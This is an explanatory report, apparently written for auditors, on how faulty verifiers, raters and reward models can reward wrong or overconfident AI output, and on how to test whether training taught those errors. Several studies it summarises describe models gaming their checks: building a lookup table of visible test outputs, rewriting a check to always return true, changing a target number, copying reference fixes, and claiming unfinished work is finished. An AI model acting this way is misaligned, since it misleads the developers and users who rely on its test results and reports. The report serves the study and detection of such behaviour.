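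Zhang then classified all 2,821 suspected false passes from the main model's runs. Of these, 47.6% were really wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). In most of the others, the replacement tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required a particular convention or timed out. This analysis was exploratory, and its rules changed along the way. The share was 68.8% in the first version and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the replacement tests. An auditor who skips the reading step could therefore report twice as many false passes as there are.

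Replacing the tests made the training score more accurate but hardly improved the model. Training reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the replacements. On exercises outside the training set, which Zhang always scored with the larger suites, the models trained on the replacement tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The upper limit on that advantage was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

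Repairs could take little work, since 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the suspected false passes. But Zhang did not retrain the model with only those 18 repaired, so the effect of a partial repair is an estimate from the counts.

The false passes made up about 15% of rewarded answers at both the start and the end of training. When Zhang sampled the models from before this training, they already gave most of the same wrong outputs. The original tests evidently rewarded these mistakes without causing them.

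These results come from very small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang repeated the experiment on two others of that size, from DeepSeek and Meta, and the check made before training worked on both. Longer runs of 800 steps on these two models also showed no increase in false passes, although the runs on Meta's model could easily have missed a slow one. The exercises were also short, and a larger model working on a long task has more ways to pass without finishing.

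### Random errors and exploitable ones

Other experiments with faulty verifiers have ended much worse. In an October 2026 review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

Suppose a verifier rewards a wrong answer with probability a and refuses a right one with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

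1 − a − b

If the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing about the answer except whether it is right, training should still favour right answers as long as this number is above zero, though the signal is weaker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, which cuts the number from 1 to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. Some models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

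The calculation is not a useful guide when the model can produce whatever triggers the verifier's error. In another study from the review, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

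Zhang's false passes also came from consistent errors, since the same weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Gupta and Joshi still group them with errors that a model can't exploit, probably because each gap in the tests earned reward on only one exercise. Returning the middle item of a list helps only with a badly tested median exercise, whereas a magic word works on every question. An auditor should therefore count false passes and also check whether one trick passes on many tasks. Even a trick that rarely appears before training can become dominant if it is reliably rewarded.

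The evidence for this distinction is fairly narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

### Side effects that the tests miss

Even a strong test suite can miss an error if it only checks that the requested work is there. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the verifiers of two benchmarks for agents that operate everyday software. Researchers also use tasks from both benchmarks for training. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich took a correct run, which sends three requests, and repeated the last one. The altered run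 still passed because the tests match requests to people but don't count the requests.

Abrich tried the same edit on 48 AppWorld tasks. It usually changed nothing further in the saved data, but in six tasks, built from two templates, it created a real duplicate that the tests accepted. In WorkArena, where agents fill in forms, a verifier that ran once after submission passed all 36 valid runs that had also filled in a field nobody asked for. Abrich confirmed no false passes among the runs with missing work or wrong values. In AppWorld, adding a line that required exactly one new request per person fixed the tests for the payment task, and a similar count fixed the other template. The corrected tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs.

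An agent that sent four requests and reported sending three would be making a confident error, and the original tests would give it a full score. The reward wouldn't push a model towards sending duplicates, since a correct run scores just as well, but it wouldn't discourage them either. To find errors like this, an auditor has to compare the saved data before and after the task. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts show that the verifiers have gaps, but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss.

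### Weak attempts that look like gaming

Work that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may have been written to game the tests, or it may be an honest attempt with a bug, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features as they worked. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. The paper calls the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate the "reward hacking gap" and treats any positive gap as gaming.

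Their results suggest that most of the gap came from unfinished work rather than clever exploits. Models of all abilities passed nearly all the visible tests, but the more capable ones, as measured by a general-knowledge benchmark, had smaller gaps. Unfinished work would explain this, because better programmers finish more of the job. If exploits were the main cause, the more capable models might well have had larger gaps, since they should be better at finding exploits. The gap also tended to be larger on bigger programs, which have more features that need to work together. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

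Zhao and colleagues also inspected some of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent that had to write a C compiler instead built a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program directing the agent discarded an earlier, genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, because the table scored higher.

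A more typical failure was a database whose separate commands all worked but couldn't share information. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had built what the visible tests checked, and Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but extra tests widened it by 25 points on the compiler task, so poor coverage was not the only problem.

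*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes the same confusion in a training experiment. The group built about 750 coding problems, planted 26 kinds of loophole in their verifiers, and added a secure verifier for comparison. It then trained Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning and tracked the difference between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores. The difference grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts with bugs, which the flawed verifier had passed because its tests covered too little. An auditor who took the growing difference as a measure of learned hacking would have overstated it.

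When a buggy program earns full reward, training reinforces it equally whether the model tried to exploit the tests or simply missed a case, so accidental passes still count when the auditor asks what training favoured. The difference matters when the auditor describes the immediate cause, because claiming that the model aimed at the grader requires evidence of intent, beyond the fact that its incomplete work passed.

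### Signs of an exploitable suite

Special-casing, in which a program recognises the test inputs or contains the expected outputs, is the clearest example of code that is hard to explain as an honest mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit tests, treats passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones as inconclusive evidence of hacking. It counts a solution as hacking only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns a fixed answer designed to pass them. The count covers only solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise appear perfectly honest. An AI monitor labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

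Some programs fit neither description. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) puts these in a separate class, called heuristic, if they may not generalize but show no sign of having been built around the tests. It also doesn't count just reading the test files as hacking. Both rules are sensible for an audit, because programmers often write code that works only for common cases and have good reasons to read tests.

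Edits to the tests or the task are another strong sign. In the main *Countdown-Code* experiment, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and they could change the files that defined the problem and the check. One Qwen model learned to rewrite the check so it always returned true. A smaller one changed the target to a number it could reach. Comparing the files before and after the run reveals both kinds of edit.

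Models can also copy a known solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up. The developers then switched off network access, removed the project history that contained the fixes, and made the verifier undo any changes to the tests. A copied fix may be correct, so the main problem with these passes is that they overstate the model's skill, more than that they let wrong work through. But rewarding copying can teach a model to look for answers it won't have later.

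Repetition helps distinguish an exploit from ordinary bugs. In Zhang's study, on the exercise with the largest persistent group of false passes, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, as one would expect from honest attempts with different mistakes. By contrast, the larger Qwen model in *Countdown-Code* edited the test file in nearly all its hacks. If the same behavior appears across unrelated tasks, particularly ones the model can solve properly, the test suite is probably exploitable and the model has probably learned to exploit it, whether or not the exploit was deliberate.

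Finally, the auditor can check whether the model's claims of success depend on passing the tests or on completing the task correctly. In the median example, the auditor would run the exercise many times and record whether the visible tests passed, whether the function handled even-length lists, and whether the model said it was finished. If the model claims success whenever the tests pass, even when the function is wrong, its claims depend on the tests. The model may not have thought of even-length lists, so the auditor should ask it separately how to find the median of one. If it answers correctly, missing knowledge becomes a less likely explanation.

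Even if wrong work could pass the tests, that may explain why the model left the function unfinished better than it explains the confident report. Unit tests check only the code, so the reward is the same whether or not the accompanying message admits a gap.

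## Checking whether raters or the reward model favoured confident wording

Unlike unit tests and answer keys, human raters and reward models judge the whole reply, so they can reward a model for sounding sure. An auditor investigating confidently worded errors should examine both the raters' labels and the reward model's scores, because either could be the source of the problem.

### How comparisons become scores

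A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers commonly turn these choices into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters have a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To build a reward model, a developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains it until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), points out that this number has to cover helpfulness, honesty and everything else the raters cared about. If they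 also liked assertive answers, that preference is included in the same number.

Suppose raters compare two equally correct answers, one plain and one hedged, and pick the plain one 60% of the time. The scores that fit these choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This small gap affects training whenever the model writes both hedged and plain answers to a prompt. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under accuracy-only grading. Under these scores, the plain ones still get 0.41 more, so training favours confident wording even on questions the model can't answer.

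The effect can become large over a whole training run. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. If training reached the best possible policy under that penalty, it would multiply the odds of plain wording by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, the odds would rise about 58-fold, and a model that used to hedge half its answers would hedge fewer than 2% of them. Real training usually stops well short of this, but a 60–40 preference among raters could still make the model favour plain wording much more strongly than the raters did.

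### Rater preference and reward-model blind spots

A rater preference is a fault in the human labels, where raters picked confident answers more often than the content justified. The reward model then learned to do the same. A reward-model blind spot shows up in the scores but not in the labels. Since a rater preference normally shows up in the scores too, an auditor has to check both the scores and the labels to distinguish the two faults.

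| Do the labels favour confidence? | Do the scores favour confidence? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rater preference, which the reward model learned |
| No | Yes | Reward-model blind spot |
| Yes | No | Rater preference that did not reach this reward model |
| No | No | Some other cause |

If the raters favoured confident wording, collecting new labels from them won't fix the problem unless they get better instructions or a way to check the answers. If only the reward model favoured it, the developer can leave the rating process unchanged and retrain the reward model on examples that separate confidence from quality.

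Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for both faults in five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it. On average, people slightly disliked answers with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models preferred them (+0.36).

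Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the comparisons that the reward models had learned from. When only one answer used jargon, raters had picked it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model may therefore exaggerate a slight preference already present in its labels, so an auditor should report the size and direction of the preference for both the raters and the reward model.

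### Testing the labels

To test the labels, an auditor can run a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of an answer changes the odds that a rater picks it:

log-odds of picking A = a + b × (confidence) + c × (correctness) + d × (length)

Each term in brackets is answer A's value minus answer B's. The coefficient b measures the preference for confidence with correctness and length held fixed. Here is an invented example with 900 comparisons, each between a confident answer and a hedged one of about the same length.

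| Which answer is right? | Comparisons | Rater picked the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confident one | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Both or neither | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| Only the hedged one | 100 | 36 (36%) |
| Total | 900 | 576 (64%) |

The overall 64% exaggerates the preference for confident answers, because those answers were right more often. When both answers were right or both were wrong, correctness couldn't explain the choice, and raters still picked the confident one 60% of the time (95% interval 56% to 64%). A regression on all 900 comparisons gives b = 0.41 and c = 0.98. These raters cared more about correctness than confidence, but they did prefer confident answers.

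Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, ran regressions of this kind on widely used preference datasets, controlling for length. They used a program to find recurring differences between paired answers and a language model to describe each one, rather than choosing the features in advance. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 percentage points less likely to win. On Reddit data, a definitive, unqualified answer was 8 points more likely to win. But in PRISM, where annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, an answer that asserted a definite opinion was 8 points less likely to win.

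So raters don't favour confidence in every dataset, and a result from one may not apply to another. An auditor also needs a test that holds correctness fixed, which Movva and colleagues could not do because they removed questions with objectively correct answers. Their HH-RLHF feature also combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question, and a rater could reasonably dislike deflection for being unhelpful.

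Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Feedback Forensics* that votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, mildly favoured confidence. They had an AI annotator mark which answer showed more of a given trait, then measured how well the marks agreed with the votes on a scale from −1 to 1. More confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. If every pair had differed in confidence, 0.10 would mean that users picked the more confident answer about 55% of the time. Factual correctness scored only 0.11, which may reflect the difficulty of checking facts as much as what users value. These are simple correlations, so part of the confidence score could be due to differences in correctness or length.

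### How people respond to hedges

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that an answer's assertiveness affected how people perceived its quality, including its factual accuracy. Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF than before. A developer who keeps collecting labels on such a model's answers may therefore be rewarding errors that raters are now less likely to catch.

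*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that hedging can make people less likely to accept an answer. In one experiment, people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong replies when it stated them plainly. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong replies and no others, acceptance of the wrong replies fell to 34%, and people's average rating of how likely they were to be correct fell from 63 to 46 out of 100. Acceptance of right replies hardly changed.

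The hedges helped people reject errors, which is good for users, but the same reaction has a bad effect in a training comparison. If a rater can't tell that two answers are both wrong, and only one is hedged, the rater will probably think the unhedged one is more likely to be right and pick it, so the answer with the honest warning gets less reward.

People who can check the answer seem much less affected by confident wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that human judges went by correctness and ignored phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident". The test included simple tasks, like converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, where the judges could probably tell which answer was right. An auditor should therefore find out how well the raters could check the answers. A preference for confidence is most likely where raters had little time, no reference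 answer and no expertise in the subject.

### Scoring edited pairs

To test the reward model, an auditor takes one answer, writes a second version that differs only in the suspected feature, and scores both. To test for confidence, the versions might be "The answer is 42" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42". Both give the same answer, so any consistent difference in score comes from the wording. The auditor should repeat this with many answers, both right and wrong, from tasks like the one where the error occurred. To test for false claims of completed work, the auditor could pair the same unfinished code with two messages, one describing it as finished and one listing what is missing.

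Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High confidence scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer had different confidence scores, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when that answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one, the models rewarded the worse answer more highly much more often than they did without confidence scores.

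They then used a reward model with this fault to train Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and compared the results with those from a corrected reward model. They corrected the reward model by training it further to give a higher score for high confidence on the better answer and for low confidence on the worse one. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The table gives results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The last column is an estimate that assumes all the calibration error was overconfidence.

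| Llama3-8B, answering without written reasoning | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average stated confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41% | 0.46 | 87% |
| Ordinary reward model, confidence never requested | 47% | 0.43 | 89% |
| Ordinary reward model, confidence sometimes requested | 44% | 0.55 | 99% |
| Corrected reward model, confidence sometimes requested | 47% | 0.40 | 87% |

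The last two rows are the most useful to an auditor because they differ only in the reward model. When the ordinary reward model scored answers that included a stated confidence, the language model learned to state near certainty about everything. By the same estimate, its average confidence was at least 98% on all six test datasets, including a set of maths problems on which it got about 10% right. Training with the corrected reward model gave a lower calibration error on all six, and accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points.

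Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary training worsened calibration generally. Their figures for this model don't really support that, since calibration error fell on four of the six datasets when no training prompt included a request for confidence. Accuracy rose on those four datasets, which alone would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration worsened most clearly when the reward model's input included the confidence statement.

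### Tests on newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with ordinary hedges instead of numbers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer, so a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The table gives results for two of the stronger models, from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. By that standard, all the percentages should be high.

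| How often the hedged answer outscored a plain wrong answer | Maths word problems | MMLU (exam questions) | PlausibleQA (factual questions) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, hedged answer wrong | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Skywork, hedged answer right | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |
| Allen Institute, hedged answer wrong | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Allen Institute, hedged answer right | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% |

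On the maths problems, the Skywork model almost always scored a wrong answer higher when the hedge was removed. It also scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one about three times out of four. Across all five reward models, hedging the right answer made it 22.6 percentage points less likely to beat a wrong one. Only the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA usually scored hedged wrong answers above plain ones. Because of such exceptions, an auditor should test the reward model on the type of question that produced the error rather than rely on an average.

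A fairly simple correction removed much of the bias. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The Skywork model then gave hedged wrong answers the higher score 47% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. An auditor could use the same method to rescore the training answers and see how many comparisons had depended on the hedges.

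Fein and colleagues scored answers but did not test the labels behind each reward model for the same preference, so the bias could have come from the raters or appeared during reward-model training. They also didn't train any language models on the rewards, so the figures show only what these reward models would favour, not what a language model would learn from them.

### AI judges

Edited pairs can also test general-purpose language models that act as judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five such judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by adding hedges or expressions of certainty to answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The judges had the reference answer, so tone should not have mattered. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers in their original wording but only 47.8% with hedges added. The much larger Llama-3-70B changed much less,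 from 94.8% to 91.8%.

Most judges also marked down expressions of certainty, though less severely than hedges. They seem to have preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, although awkward editing may be part of the reason. One edited answer reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a judge might mark down for its style alone.

These judges are old, and the effect was smaller in larger models, so it may be weak in current ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested more recent judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on related features. The judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The researchers did not test confidence, so an auditor would have to run edited pairs on the particular judge, with the grading instructions the developer used in training.

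### The pattern to look for

If training rewarded confident wording, the model should rarely hedge, even when its answers to the same question conflict. To check this, an auditor can ask each question ten times and compare how often the model hedges when its answers agree with how often it hedges when they conflict, as DeepSeek-V3's did about Adam Kalai's birthday. A model whose wording reflected its uncertainty would express doubt in most of the conflicting answers, while a model rewarded for confidence should hedge about equally often in both cases.

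Such a reward should also change tone more than accuracy. A model can easily learn to add "certainly" or delete "I think", and this raises its reward on every question, while learning a missing fact helps with only one. Consistent with this, changing the reward model in Leng and colleagues' comparison changed stated confidence much more than accuracy.

Models often give wrong answers without hedging, so finding this in one model is weak evidence of a faulty reward. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that across the models it tested, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Only 2.1% were openly assertive, so an auditor who searched only for words like "definitely" would miss nearly all of the confident errors. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also found that the words models use to express confidence don't reliably indicate whether their answers are right.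 The auditor needs to know whether hedging fell during the stage that used the suspected reward, and whether it fell most on questions where the model's answers conflict.

### Length, format and real correctness

Hedges make answers longer, so a preference about length can look like a preference about confidence. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports hedge counts for a dataset of 1,000 paired answers. The preferred answers contained 6.05 hedge words on average and the rejected ones 4.43, but most of that difference was due to length. The preferred answers averaged 138.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 107.2, so the rates were 4.4 and 4.1 hedge words per hundred tokens.

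Some newer reward models, trained to resist padding, now penalise length too heavily. In one test by Fein and colleagues, the Allen Institute model scored the right answer to a maths problem above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the right answer was of ordinary length, but only 56.2% of the time when it was padded to nearly three times that length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a model often writes more when it is unsure, because it qualifies and elaborates. A penalty on length could therefore remove hedges even if nobody had any preference about confidence. To rule this out, an auditor can add a neutral phrase to the plain version, such as "Looking at the question as it is written", so that both versions are about equally long.

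Format and fluency cause similar problems. Findeis and colleagues found that the strongest preference in the Arena votes was for structured formatting, and a list of short points leaves less room for "I think" than a paragraph does. Both answers in an edited pair should therefore have the same layout. If a language model does the editing, it may also polish the prose. Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model rewrite the answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrite it again to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites, so any general polish affected both.

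The hardest confound to remove is that confident answers are right more often. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. A rater who can't check the facts therefore has a sensible reason to prefer the confident answer. Even raters who always check the facts can choose the confident answer more often. In the invented example, if the raters had cared just as much about correctness but had no preference about tone, the confident answer would still have won about 55% of the 900 comparisons.

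A reward model that is poor at recognising right answers may learn an easier pattern instead, that answers without hedges tend to win. Movva and colleagues note more generally that a model can learn a feature even if raters didn't actually care about it. A blind spot can therefore arise even when the labels contain no errors. The shortcut does little harm while confident answers tend to be correct. But a language model trained on the reward can drop its hedges without getting any more answers right, and confidence then stops being a reliable sign of correctness.

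## Checking whether training taught the error it rewarded

Training can reward an error without making it more common, as happened with the wrong programs that passed Zhang's weak tests. An auditor who finds a faulty reward still has to show that the model learned the error from it.

### Four links between a reward and an error

The claim that a reward taught an error has four links, and the auditor needs a different record to test each one.

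| Link | Record that tests it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred in the model's training samples | Saved samples, especially from the first steps |
| It scored higher than other answers to the same task | The reward for each sample, grouped by task |
| It became more common during training | Checkpoints, all tested on the same prompts |
| It carried over to the setting where the error appeared | Tests in that setting, before and after training |

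The first two links work together, because reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does at least occasionally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the relation for an idealised form of training. Suppose a share p of the answers to a prompt show some behaviour, and these answers score d points more on average than the others. A small amount of training then changes the share by about

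k × p(1 − p) × d

where k measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. With the same d, a behaviour found in half the samples grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them, and 2,500 times as fast as one found in 0.01%. If the model does something once in 10,000 answers, a run of 77,000 answers will contain only about eight examples for the reward to act on.

Scores for invented and honest answers have to be compared within the same task. If a model invented summaries mostly on easy tasks, those summaries could have a high average reward even though honest answers to the same requests would have scored just as well. Shapira and colleagues found that the higher-scoring behavior varied by prompt. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward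 models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they then generated several ordinary replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This test involved no training, so it shows which behavior the reward favors but not what a model would learn.

For the fourth link, the auditor needs to know where the reward applied and where the error appeared. Behavior learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

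### Rewarded behaviour that models did not learn

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known faults in a grader to see which ones a model would exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge, which scored each answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature. They tested each of four features on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

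| Rewarded feature | Tasks | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio with good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | Never | – |
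| Fixed format | Health | Never | – |

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the two exceptions arose because the rewarded behaviors were rare. Models seldom end an instruction-following task with a blessing or answer a complicated health question in a rigid format, so few samples would have earned the bonus. The researchers think much longer training might have changed the result. Still, an auditor who had read only the judges' instructions would have expected the model to learn all eight habits.

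The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and took longest to spread, perhaps because a feature spreads faster when it appears in answers that score well anyway. This pattern comes from six runs of one small model, so it is only a rough guide.

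A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier. When the bonus rewarded particular words on health questions, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70. But the format habit took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked outright, the model produced this format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. An auditor can run the same check by asking the starting checkpoint to produce the behaviour. If the checkpoint rarely succeeds, training will probably teach the behaviour slowly.

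Wang and colleagues suggest finding out when a habit began by measuring it at widely spaced checkpoints, then looking more closely at the period when it rose. In one of their trials, an AI detector looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and reported that exploitation had begun at step 631, although it had begun around step 116. An auditor relying on that date could easily blame a change in the reward or data that came after the habit. EleutherAI's models learned their planted exploits slowly, so a short run can also end too early to show any growth.

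A mistake can even become rarer when training rewards it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, an accepted answer had about a 13% chance of being wrong. That chance fell to 2.5% when the accepted mistake was different for every problem. When the mistake was the same for all 64, the chance averaged 16% across ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%.

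The difference arises because the same weights produce every answer. If the verifier accepts "99" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, training mostly teaches the model not to write "99". When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the mistake made almost no difference. With large training steps, even a mistake accepted on only one problem became more common. The setting is very artificial, but the results are another reason to check whether the same mistake is accepted on many tasks.

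Finally, models respond differently to the same reward. *Countdown-Code* used reinforcement learning to train eight models on puzzles whose tests they could tamper with. Only two learned to tamper with the tests, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that covered all four links. The fault was stylistic rather than factual. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The audit was easier than most because a text search can find the word "goblin", whereas somebody has to check an invented summary against its source.

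OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1 and "gremlin" by 52%. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, it looked at where the mentions came from. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training caused the habit, because the Nerdy prompt asked for "playful use of language" and people who chose that personality may already have been fonder of goblins.

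For the first two links, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because the outputs came from the same tasks, the higher scores can't be explained by goblins turning up in easier tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or a general playfulness that came with them. Scoring the same outputs with and without the creature words could have tested this.

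OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference in scores or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward had been equally likely to go either way in each dataset, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time, assuming the datasets were independent. That is fairly good evidence that the reward favoured the creatures, though it is weaker if OpenAI compared many reward signals before this one stood out.

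For the third link, OpenAI tracked mentions in responses with the Nerdy prompt and found that they increased over training. For the fourth, it tracked mentions without the prompt and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion. The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to ordinary conversation. This is the most likely explanation, but another influence that raised mentions in both conditions would have produced the same pattern.

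The model's habit of mentioning goblins probably spread through reused outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspect words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

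OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of creatures fell. This doesn't prove that the reward caused them, because retiring the personality removed a prompt and left the trained model unchanged. The prompt accompanied two thirds of the mentions, so they were likely to fall whatever had caused them. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never launched with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so either the old reward or the reused outputs could have been responsible.

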